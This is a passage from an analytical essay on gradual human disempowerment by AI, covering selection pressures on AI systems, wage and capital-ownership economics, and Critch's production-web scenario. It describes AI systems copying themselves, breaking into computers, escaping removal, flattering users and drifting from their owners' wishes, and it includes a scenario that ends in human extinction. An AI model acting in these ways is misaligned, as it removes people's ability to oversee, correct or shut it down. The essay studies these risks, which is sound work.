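Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to AI systems. He argues that competition weakens people's efforts to control AI development, so natural selection may become a dominant force in it, and that natural selection tends to favour selfishness. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. This behaviour spread without any planning by the fluke, because flukes that did it left more offspring.

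Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes make more money. Other companies copy that approach, and agents with weak constraints become common. AI systems that are hard to turn off could spread in a similar way. A company is more likely to turn off a system when doing so is easy than when the system runs its payroll, accounts and customer service. After enough rounds of replacement, most of the remaining systems will be hard to remove, even if nobody wanted that.

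A careful developer cannot stop the spread of AI agents that break the law on its own, since other developers can release less scrupulous systems that outcompete its own. This argument assumes that breaking the law is profitable. If courts reliably fined companies more than they gained from their agents' lawbreaking, those agents would spread more slowly than honest ones.

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats share blood with hungry members of their group, and worker ants raise young that are not their own. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would protect people:

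- Animals that can expect a favour in return do well by helping each other. AI systems might cooperate with people for this reason only as long as people had something useful to offer.
- Helping relatives spreads when the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds the cost to the helper. AI systems would be much more like each other than like people.
- Groups whose members help each other can defeat groups whose members do not. But a group of AI systems might do better without people in it, and such groups are often vicious to outsiders.

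Greater intelligence might make AI systems more moral, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems that know them act on them. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about half.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to systems that learn from data in ways their makers do not fully understand. The move did reduce transparency, but developers made it mainly because learning systems could do far more, and the example does not show selection for selfishness.

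### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the main reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people choose which dogs reproduce and keep aggressive ones from breeding. Selection usually produces selfish creatures when nobody makes that choice. AI systems are domesticated like dogs, since developers decide which ones to build, copy and withdraw.

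Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that people have also bred fighting dogs, and that an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. They claim that the result depends on what the breeders want. Competition between breeders can improve safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected competition to lower standards.

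The airline example is less reassuring when the harm falls on someone else. Passengers refuse to fly with a dangerous airline because they would be on the plane. The buyer of an AI system that manipulates other people, or makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, may have no such reason to refuse it. Aviation also had regulators who understood how aircraft fail. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers often cannot explain what it does, but they see no reason why either problem should favour selfishness.

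Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In one ecosystem experiment, Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time in a closed digital world. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone having programmed them to.

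The two sides disagree about how close AI is to that condition. Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, so a company may select for obedience while platforms using its model select for engagement and criminals select for the ability to attack. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, as when thousands of medieval farmers each chose their own seed. Breeders with different tastes should also make it less likely that all AI systems end up with the same bad trait. This is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will develop drives of their own, but it does little for people whom a system harms on a breeder's behalf, as Boudry more or less accepts in comparing such products to cigarettes.

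Breeders can also get something they did not intend. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders chose animals by appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a company may run millions of copies of the same model, so an undetected flaw could harm far more people than a badly bred dog could.

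Boudry also argues that a model's deceptive answers don't serve any interest of its own, because their success doesn't affect its future spread. This seems too strong. Hendrycks notes that people reward AI systems for appearing useful and for telling them what they want to hear. If a flattering model keeps more customers, its maker has a reason to make the next version flattering too, whether or not the model wants this.

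Both sides would ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves in the wild. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They agree that evolution did not produce this ability, but it could allow evolution to begin. Imperfect attempts to remove such systems would then favour those hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks such escapes are likely at some point, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the escaped ones. The defenders would have to keep up, which would be harder if an escaped system could improve itself quickly.

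### Can goodness compete?

Even if breeders keep control, they compete with each other. At the same 2025 workshop, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked the most general form of the question, whether goodness can compete. If some actors care about leisure, beauty or the weak, and others care only about growing, the second group might take over. His extreme case is "locusts", actors that want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible.

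People are likely to become uncompetitive as workers, but their values need not disappear as a result. A parent can hire a guard to protect a child without being stronger than the guard. Similarly, people could in principle direct AI systems that work and fight for them, provided they kept the necessary ownership and authority.

Building AI that pursues good aims may also cost more or take longer. Researchers call this extra expense or delay an *alignment tax*. Better techniques could reduce it, perhaps to almost nothing. Arms races are different because an agreement could help everyone in them.

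The hardest problem is that good values may be a competitive handicap. An actor that refuses to lie, has to protect fragile human bodies or stops to consider whether a plan is right may lose to one that does none of these things. An agreement will not help against an actor that only wants to consume and multiply, because it is already doing what it wants.

The usual reply, called the *strategy-stealing assumption*, is that actors with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and use the proceeds differently. Suppose two actors each own half of an economy in which investments return 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its income on the people it cares about, so it grows by only 8%. Its share falls to 1% in about 230 years under the replicator equation. If it is patient, it can keep its half by reinvesting everything now and spending later.

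People's basic needs cannot be postponed, but they do not have to grow as fast as the economy. If meeting them took only 1% of an actor's income, the actor would grow by 9.9% a year instead of 10%, and its share of the economy would take about 4,600 years to fall to 1%. An actor can therefore afford moderate generosity for a very long time if it only slows investment. Refusing to deceive or attack others could be a much greater disadvantage, since losing a single war can matter more than centuries of compound growth.

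Honesty and restraint can also be advantages. A company known for cheating has trouble finding suppliers, and an actor that keeps its promises can make agreements that others cannot. But the benefit goes mainly to those with something to trade, so AI systems might cooperate closely with each other while people receive little. Good values also have to survive only against the rivals that actually exist, and actors that only consume and spread, like locusts, may never appear.

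Actors can also keep values that cost them money if something protects them from competition. A firm with a monopoly can afford generous holidays, and a church with an endowment can maintain a choir that brings in no money. A law that binds all competitors goes further by removing the disadvantage of keeping such a value. Where child labor is banned, a factory that refuses to employ children loses nothing to competitors under the same law, though it can still lose business to factories in countries without one.

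## How people could lose purchasing power in the economy

When a bakery sells $100 of bread, it might pay $60 to its workers and leave $40 for its owners. The workers spend their wages on rent, clothes and other people's products, and businesses that want their money make what they want to buy. Most production is by people and for people. Kulveit and colleagues give rough figures for the United States, where about 60% of output has gone to workers for more than a century and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

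AI could break the economic cycle at the point where people earn wages for their work. Suppose the bakery buys machines and now pays its workers only $5 of every $100 in sales. The other $95 goes to the bakery's owners and the companies that supply the machines, who spend or invest it. Bakers who have lost their jobs buy less, other buyers take their place, and production shifts towards what those buyers want. Because every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone, there would still be buyers for what machines make, but who can buy it depends on who receives that income.

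### Where the income goes

A short formula keeps track of this:

people's share of income = labour share + (capital share × fraction of capital that people own)

The labour share is the part of all income that pays for human work. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and land. People now own practically all capital, directly or through pension funds, charities and governments, so they receive practically all income. If wages fell to zero, they would still receive practically all income as long as they kept this capital. If they owned only half of it, they would receive half of all income.

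Falling wages alone therefore do not take income away from people as a whole. One of four other things has to happen:

- A few people own nearly all the capital, so most people receive little even though humanity receives everything.
- Owners keep reinvesting their profits in more machines instead of buying things for people.
- A government, or anyone else with enough force, takes people's assets.
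- AI systems come to hold assets of their own, legally or in practice.

People can have more money even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy grows tenfold while their share falls from 100% to 20%, they have twice as much money as before, though they may not be able to buy twice as much if land and energy become expensive.

Ownership can become concentrated without new laws or independent AI, and this concentration is already far advanced. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This figure covers businesses outside farming, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% above. The poorer half of US households held 2.5% of household wealth in late 2025, according to *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), a series in the US central bank's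 FRED database. They held only 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) puts the total wealth of the poorer half of households at $4.28 trillion in mid-2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* counts 67.7 million households in this half, which works out to an average of about $63,000 each. At a 5% annual return, that would give each household about $3,200 a year. Suppose the poorer half now receives 15% of all income, most of it from work. If wages disappeared and its share fell to 2.5%, the economy would have to become six times as large to keep that half's total income the same.

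### Why firms would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to adopt AI. The most familiar is competition, which pushes firms to automate decisions as well as routine work. A retailer whose managers approve every order may lose business to one whose software changes suppliers within seconds. Firms therefore have a reason to remove human supervision as well as labour, even if the supervisors were catching mistakes.

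AI is also cheap to copy. Training ten more radiologists takes years, but a company that needs ten more copies of an AI system only has to pay for the computing power. This gives investors a reason to prefer businesses that can grow by copying AI, although the supply of chips and electricity still limits how fast those businesses can all grow at once.

The law also requires employers to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and to meet safety standards for human workers, but few such rules apply to software. In the United States, payroll tax adds 7.65% to most wages, so a worker with a salary of $60,000 costs the employer about $64,600. An AI system that does the same job for $62,000 is cheaper, even though it costs more than the worker's salary. Taxes on AI could close this gap.

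The remaining pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, can begin before a machine is good enough for the job. A student who expects software to translate contracts in five years has little reason to train as a legal translator. Five years later, law firms cannot find enough translators, so they buy the software, perhaps even if it is worse than a human. Employers make such a shortage more likely when they stop hiring beginners. Each firm would rather leave training to others, because the firm that pays for it shares the benefit with every firm that later employs the person.

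These pressures give firms a reason to automate. How far wages would fall depends on how much work is left for people and how much equipment they have to do it with.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model all work as small tasks ranked by the computing power a machine would need to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty as well as people can, and that level keeps rising. The tasks depend on each other, so a surplus of easy work cannot make up for a shortage of hard work. In the model, everyone who wants a job has one, at whatever wage the market sets.

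Automation raises that wage by making the economy more productive, which increases demand for the tasks that only people can do, but lowers it by crowding displaced workers into those tasks. Labour remains scarce as long as there is less of it for each human-only task than there is capital for each automated one. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If the amount of capital stayed the same, labour would stop being scarce when machines could do 82% of tasks (4.6/5.6). The wage would then equal the return on a machine doing the same work, about a third of the starting wage, even though only people could do the remaining 18% of tasks.

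Building more machines postpones that point, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
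| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A burst, followed by a long tail of difficult tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Faster automation helps workers up to a point. If difficult tasks never run out, Korinek and Suh's formulas imply that wages eventually grow by 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks annually, and by 18% when they take over 9%. Beyond that, investment cannot keep up with automation. Wage growth drops to 6% when machines take over 15% of the remaining tasks each year, and above 18% wages collapse. These numbers depend on the model's settings, which assume very productive capital, and are not forecasts.

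Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of all income goes to resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But a society could keep wages up by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

None of these scenarios makes people as a whole poorer. The model has a single household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it receives 100% of income throughout. In the baseline AGI scenario its wage collapses, but output eventually grows by 18% a year and the household becomes enormously rich. In the long run it reinvests about 56% of output and consumes the rest. This reinvestment is harmless as long as the household can decide to spend more. But the collapse in wages would be disastrous for a real family with no investments.

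### A boom that leaves later generations poorer

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single household with generations who look after only themselves. People live for two periods of roughly 30 to 40 years each, working when young and spending all their savings when old. The economy produces "corn", which stands for everything machines can make using physical capital and computer code, and "prayer", which stands for services that only people can provide. Skilled workers can write code or provide prayer.

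After the technological advance, 70% of code remains useful from one period to the next, whereas before it all had to be rewritten each period. Programmers' wages rise because their code brings in money for longer, and others move into programming. But code accumulates, so new programmers have to compete with programs written by people who have since died. Demand for programmers falls, and most return to jobs in prayer, where wages also fall.

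In one simulation, national income rises to 7.8% above its starting level, then falls to 4.2% below it. Wages rise 7.6%, then fall to 24.8% below where they started, and labour's share of income drops from 75% to 57.5%. The generation that is young when the boom begins gains the equivalent of 14.2% in lifetime welfare, while generations in the distant future lose 16.5%.

In this simulation, better technology leaves the economy poorer because young people's savings pay for its equipment. The young save a fifth of their income, so they save less when wages fall. They also spend part of their savings on the rights to old code instead of new machines. After six periods, there is over 50% more code but 65% less physical capital. People still own everything and receive 100% of income, but total income is lower, which the formula for people's share does not capture.

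The result depends heavily on how much people save. Benzell and colleagues find that if the young save 85% of their income, national income ends 16.8% above its starting level and later generations are better off, though wages are still about 2% lower. The loss also disappears if code and physical capital can fully replace each other. The household in Korinek and Suh's model avoids the problem because it plans indefinitely ahead and saves more when capital is scarce and returns are high.

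Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, argues that economists worry too little about automation because the assumptions of their favourite model guarantee a good outcome. That model, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, assumes that only people can invent new kinds of work and that families pass their gains on to their children. Kotlikoff rejects both assumptions. AI already helps to invent products, but his second objection goes too far, since many wealthy families leave large inheritances. These would help to maintain the stock of machines but wouldn't help children whose parents own nothing.

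Both models also leave out unemployment and central banks. Fornaro and Wolf argued in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) that workers will share in the gains only if governments adopt the right macroeconomic policies as AI advances. If they are right, the same technology could lead to different wages in two countries with different macroeconomic policies.

### Whether owning capital would protect people

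The most hopeful answer to falling wages is that people could live on income from property, as many retirees do now. The economy would be far larger, so even modest investments might pay well. But people would need to have investments and keep them.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, predicts that ownership will become extremely concentrated. In the past, inequality in wealth partly corrected itself. Extra tools are of little use without workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the tools, that correction stops and the share of income going to owners of capital approaches 100%. Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution,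 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares.

The gap could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and can access better investments. Private companies, which most savers cannot invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarises a milder forecast, in which equally good AI advisers earn everyone the same return and inequality stays at its current level. For inequality to stay level, everyone would also have to save at the same rate.

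In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates Trammell and Patel's claim that the labour share will fall to zero from their claim that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. Several things complicate the argument, including how quickly equipment wears out. A robot that earns $100 a year but loses $90 in value leaves its owner only $10 better off, so a large capital share need not mean fast-growing fortunes.

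Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks human owners as a group would lose their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics in nearly every society. Industry needed huge investments, which should have favored them. Yet within one or two centuries they had little power, and in many countries they lost it without violence.

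The new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and much of it went to newcomers who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners could not buy a piece of everything, just as nobody today can invest in every start-up. They also could not charge an industrialist the full value of a site, because they did not know how much a factory there would earn. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital from gains that existing owners similarly fail to capture, and to do so faster when growth is faster.

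People's share of capital depends heavily on how much of their return leaks to AI systems. Suppose people start with all the capital, everyone reinvests everything, and the leak is a fixed fraction of the return on people's capital. By the time the economy is 1,000 times as large, people own 93% of it if the leak is 1%, 50% if it is 10%, and 3% if it is 50%. Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value created in today's economy, which would correspond to a leak of more than 50%. Even with a 50% leak, people's assets would grow to 32 times their starting size, and Millidge accepts that most people might live far better than they do now.

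The main weakness of the comparison is that AI systems, unlike industrialists, cannot legally own anything. When an AI-run start-up takes business from an old company, its profits go to its human shareholders. Trammell and Patel therefore expect new fortunes to go to existing large investors, since AI entrepreneurs will themselves have owners. Their forecast differs from Millidge's mainly on whether AI systems can keep what they earn. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that act independently of any owner, and recommends preventing their development. Doing so would stop much of the flow of purchasing power from people to AI systems, and the larger danger would then be the concentration of wealth among human owners.

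Millidge also argues that shareholders could lose control of companies even if AI systems never own shares. Investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with a small stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. If AI systems run those companies faster than shareholders can follow, people may keep collecting dividends but have hardly any say in what the companies do. The dividends also depend on a state that still has reasons to enforce the owners' claims through its courts and police.

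### Jobs and output in late 2026

American data show that income has shifted away from workers, but wages have not collapsed. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.1% and hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The labour share is low because pay has grown more slowly than output. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) notes that the share has been falling for decades, as unions weakened and manufacturing moved abroad, so AI can explain at most the latest part of the decline.

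The slowdown in job creation is a more worrying sign. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) reports that American employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, and that the 29,000 jobs added in September 2026 were about a third of what economists had forecast. If employers are hiring less because they expect software to do the work, this would be anticipatory disinvestment. But there are also fewer people to hire. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, estimates that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1–1.4 million since January 2025, and links the labour force's slower growth to stricter immigration policy.

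Fornaro and Wolf cite early evidence that AI is raising firms' productivity and leading them to replace workers with capital. According to UA.News, Goldman Sachs analysts suggest that AI automation could affect 25% of all work hours, and that a 15% productivity gain from AI could displace 6–7% of jobs while also creating new ones.

Output has not surged either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that businesses outside farming produced 2.3% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Their output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, the same rate as since 1947.

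So far, this looks more like Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario than their AGI scenarios. But wages also rise at first in their baseline AGI scenario, so rising wages are weak evidence against a later collapse. If wages fell while output accelerated, that would be much stronger evidence that a collapse had begun.

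## Companies that produce mainly for each other

A steel mill sells almost nothing to households. Its customers make cars, cranes and mining equipment, and some of that equipment digs the ore for more steel. Today these chains depend on human workers and end with human customers. If machines replaced the workers, the companies could in principle do without human customers too. The economy might then grow quickly while people received almost none of what it made.

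A *production web* is a group of automated companies that supply each other and could keep running without human workers or customers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes how one might form.

### How a production web forms

Critch's story begins with software that analyses a company's accounts, work processes and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle conflicts. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, some replace their chief executives with it, and those that hold back fall behind.

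Highly automated companies can negotiate faster than people, so they do more and more business with each other. Materials suppliers, builders and power companies trade with factories whose robots can make almost anything. The group no longer needs anything from outside companies. One member develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, robots and programs replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

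People benefit for a while because the companies sell them plenty of goods very cheaply. But the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the payment records they need to follow what is happening. The courts are little help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are paying low prices.

Each company pursues something like maximum production, though its real goals are whatever its software learned in training. Even the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. As a side effect of production, the companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

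### Why changing one company would not help

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up with the companies. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A much faster version takes little more than a year. In it, self-running organisations win people over with free houses, then build factories that build more factories.

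Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever actors carry it out. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to skip the meal.

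Suppose 20 builders compete, and the directors of one refuse to let software run it. If the other 19 automate and become cheaper and quicker, customers move to them, and software ends up running nearly all construction anyway. Replacing a manager at one of the 19 wouldn't change this, because the successor would face the same competitors. A law requiring human approval of large contracts could change the result, because it would apply to all 20.

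The same thing can happen in war. If two countries each promise to destroy the other when their sensors detect an attack, a false alarm can start a war whether a computer controls the missiles or officers do, with orders to act on the computer's warning. But some of these processes are useful. Critch supports a proposal for organisations to compete at finding ways to regulate AI, which could protect people whichever organisation did it best.

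The stories' shared ending is weak evidence that a production web would form, since Critch wrote every version and assumed strong competition in each. One reviewer objected that the stories require very efficient markets, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may turn against automated companies. Real factories differ widely in productivity, which supports this objection. But the objection mostly suggests that a production web would form more slowly, unless customers kept paying extra for human work indefinitely.

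### When companies can do without households

An *input-output table* lists how much of each product companies use up in making each other product. Here is a table for an economy that makes only energy and machines, where machines wear out after one period of use:

| | To make one unit of energy | To make one machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Energy used** | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Machines used** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

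Suppose companies make 100 units of energy and 100 machines. The energy producers use 40 units of energy and 20 machines, and the machine producers use 30 units of energy and 50 machines. Together they use 70 of each, which leaves a surplus of 30. If companies reinvest everything, they use all 100 of each as inputs in the next period and can make 100/0.7, or about 143, of each. The economy grows by 43% per period and is 35 times as large after ten periods.

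The figure 0.7 is the table's *dominant eigenvalue*, written λ (lambda). It is the fraction of output that companies use up when they make the products in the proportions that allow the fastest steady growth, which here means equal amounts. It is the larger of the two solutions, 0.7 and 0.2, to the equation (0.4 − λ)(0.5 − λ) − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0. The highest steady growth rate is 1/λ − 1. The companies can maintain themselves and grow without anyone else if λ is below 1, but they must shrink if it is above 1, because they use more than they make.

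This test works only if the table includes everything production needs. A circuit that relies on human repair crews would look self-sufficient if the table left them out. Growth would also slow once land or ore became scarce.

Companies that can do without households may still serve them. If people took the whole surplus of 30 units of each product, the economy would stay the same size, and companies would still use 70% of everything they made. Heavy trade between companies is therefore normal, and the danger is that people lose their claim on the surplus.

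### What changes when production needs workers

Suppose each unit of energy and each machine also requires half a unit of labour to produce. To supply one unit of labour, workers must consume 0.2 units of energy (for heating, say) and 0.2 machines (such as a fridge). Each unit of output then uses up another 0.1 of each product through its workers' consumption. Every number in the table rises by 0.1, λ rises to 0.9, and the highest growth rate falls to 11%.

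Workers' consumption is now an input like any other. Making 100 of each product takes 100 units of labour, and workers need 20 of each to supply that labour. If they received only 16, they could supply only 80 units of labour, enough to make 80 of each product. People's implicit influence is the production companies would lose if households withheld their labour or could not get what they need to work.

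| Labour needed per unit of output | What workers must receive when companies make 100 of each product | Highest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 of each | 11% |
| 0.05 | 2 of each | 39% |
| 0 | Nothing | 43% |

In the middle row, companies have to provide workers with only a tenth as much as before. But if nothing can replace those workers, a strike would still stop all production. A few indispensable technicians may therefore have more bargaining power than millions of people whom machines could replace. That power is limited by how much a substitute would use up. If a robot could supply a unit of labour by using up 0.25 of each product, workers could not get more than that for the same labour.

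People also have to use their influence selectively. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that rely on people to restore them after failures. Natural selection can then favour AI that treats people well, but only if people restore those systems more readily than others. Checking which systems treat people well takes effort, and people who don't check share the benefit.

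Competition can help people while they still have something to sell. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that competition among AI systems increases people's share, because it affects the price of what people supply. In Critch's story, competition harms people because they end up with nothing the companies need.

### Whether loyal AI would be enough

Paul Christiano, who had also written about gradual failure, asked why a company would stop benefiting its shareholders if its AI was trying to benefit them. He argued that a company run by such an AI could trade as quickly as any other, reinvest nearly everything and still pay its shareholders when they wanted the money. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for its shareholders as other companies worked to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that Critch's story is dangerous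 only to the extent that AI systems do not do what their owners want.

A mathematical result supports Christiano. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) cites the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that profit-seeking companies in a free market can be essentially equivalent to a central plan that values only final products, not the goods companies sell each other. Production can therefore still be aimed at what people buy, however many steps separate a mine from a shopper. But this plan weights products by price, so it responds to purchases and would do nothing for someone with no money.

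Critch replied that directors might give up control on purpose. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without consulting them, even though it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree, and competition law may make agreement harder.

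Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, in which small losses can compound. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the directors wanted, only 37% would be left at the end. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors, but a loyal AI would try to correct them. Christiano replied that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owner happy at each check while drifting away from what the owner really wants. The two therefore disagree partly about what "alignment" means.

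They also disagree about how much keeping people in control would slow growth. In the two-product economy, if companies gave people one unit of each product out of every 100, the economy would still be 32 times as large after ten periods, compared with 35 times if they gave people nothing. But if human checks doubled the length of every period, it would be only 6 times as large in the same time. Supporting people may therefore slow growth only slightly, even when supervising every decision slows it severely. If people can't trust AI without constant checks, that strengthens Critch's argument and weakens Christiano's.

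Competition may also weaken people's ability to check AI systems' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that experts have an incentive to turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them, which leaves fewer people able to judge those systems' work. AI systems then increasingly check each other. Companies keep the gains from automation, while others bear much of the cost of rare disasters. The paper calls the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity is enormous but people have little control.

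Externalities would remain even if every AI system were perfectly loyal. Each company would face the same incentives as Hardin's herdsmen. If its shareholders gained more from pollution than they lost from their share of the damage, a loyal AI would pollute, even though everyone would be worse off once all companies did the same. The AI systems could explain this to their owners and help them negotiate a common rule, but no company could solve the problem by being loyal to its shareholders.

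Investors may also do too little to make AI loyal. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert resources from their owners' business. The diversion also reduces demand for human workers, who are more useful when they have AI to work with. Investors consider their own expected losses but may ignore losses to other companies. If a disloyal agent costs its owner $1 million and other companies $2 million, the owner has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million to prevent the damage.

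### Who the AI would be loyal to

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, applies Christiano's objection to the broader argument by Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of that argument depend either on misaligned AI or on power becoming concentrated among a few people. He argues that competition gives nobody a reason to let AI own things, because a person can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, leave it unsupervised, and still keep the money. He adds that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where their decisions were leading, and would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost everything.

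Davidson guesses that the loss of all human power with loyal AI is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power. In the strongest case Davidson could make for the opposite view, AI systems don't seek power but aren't fully loyal either. To keep up with rivals, people use systems that give them a little value but spend more than 99% of resources on the systems' own worthless goals. Many people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the problem. Davidson finds this scenario coherent but unlikely, partly because people could have millions of AI researchers work on making AI more loyal.

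Jan Kulveit replied that the argument holds even if AI systems are aligned in the usual sense, meaning that they do roughly what their developers want and approve of. A company's AI would serve the company and a ministry's AI the ministry, which isn't the same as serving the people officially in charge. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, though the king now has hardly any say in how the government spends it. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so the example does not show that power can slip away unnoticed.

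Davidson asked why officials would not notice that an AI system was sidelining them and change its goals. They might, but someone would need the authority to change those goals. A company's directors must act for the company, and its thousands of shareholders may disagree about what they want. An AI system that follows its official instructions perfectly could therefore leave all of them with little control.

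Some of Kulveit's critics expect the extra cost of making AI trustworthy to be mostly a one-off expense, so careful companies would catch up after an initial delay. Defenders of the argument expect the cost to recur, because each new system needs testing and rivals can always save time by skipping the tests, so careful companies would keep losing ground. One careless company might also be enough to do damage. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, people's share eventually falls to a low level if even one AI system with resources of its own cares too little about them.

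On balance, Christiano and Davidson have the better argument about human extinction. If AI systems were reliably loyal and truthful, extinction would require their owners to ignore clear warnings that they were going to die. Critch is more convincing about a world of mostly loyal AI, in which owners cannot be sure what their systems are doing and lose business whenever they stop to check. Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing about people who own little and depend on large institutions. Davidson largely accepts that such people could lose their influence, but describes this as a concentration of power.

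*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that society has to align institutions as well as individual AI systems. One of its suggestions is a higher tax on economic activity that is detached from human interests. Such activity would be hard to identify, though, because a steel mill that supplies a hospital builder and one that supplies only robot factories could have very similar accounts.

### How close today's economy is

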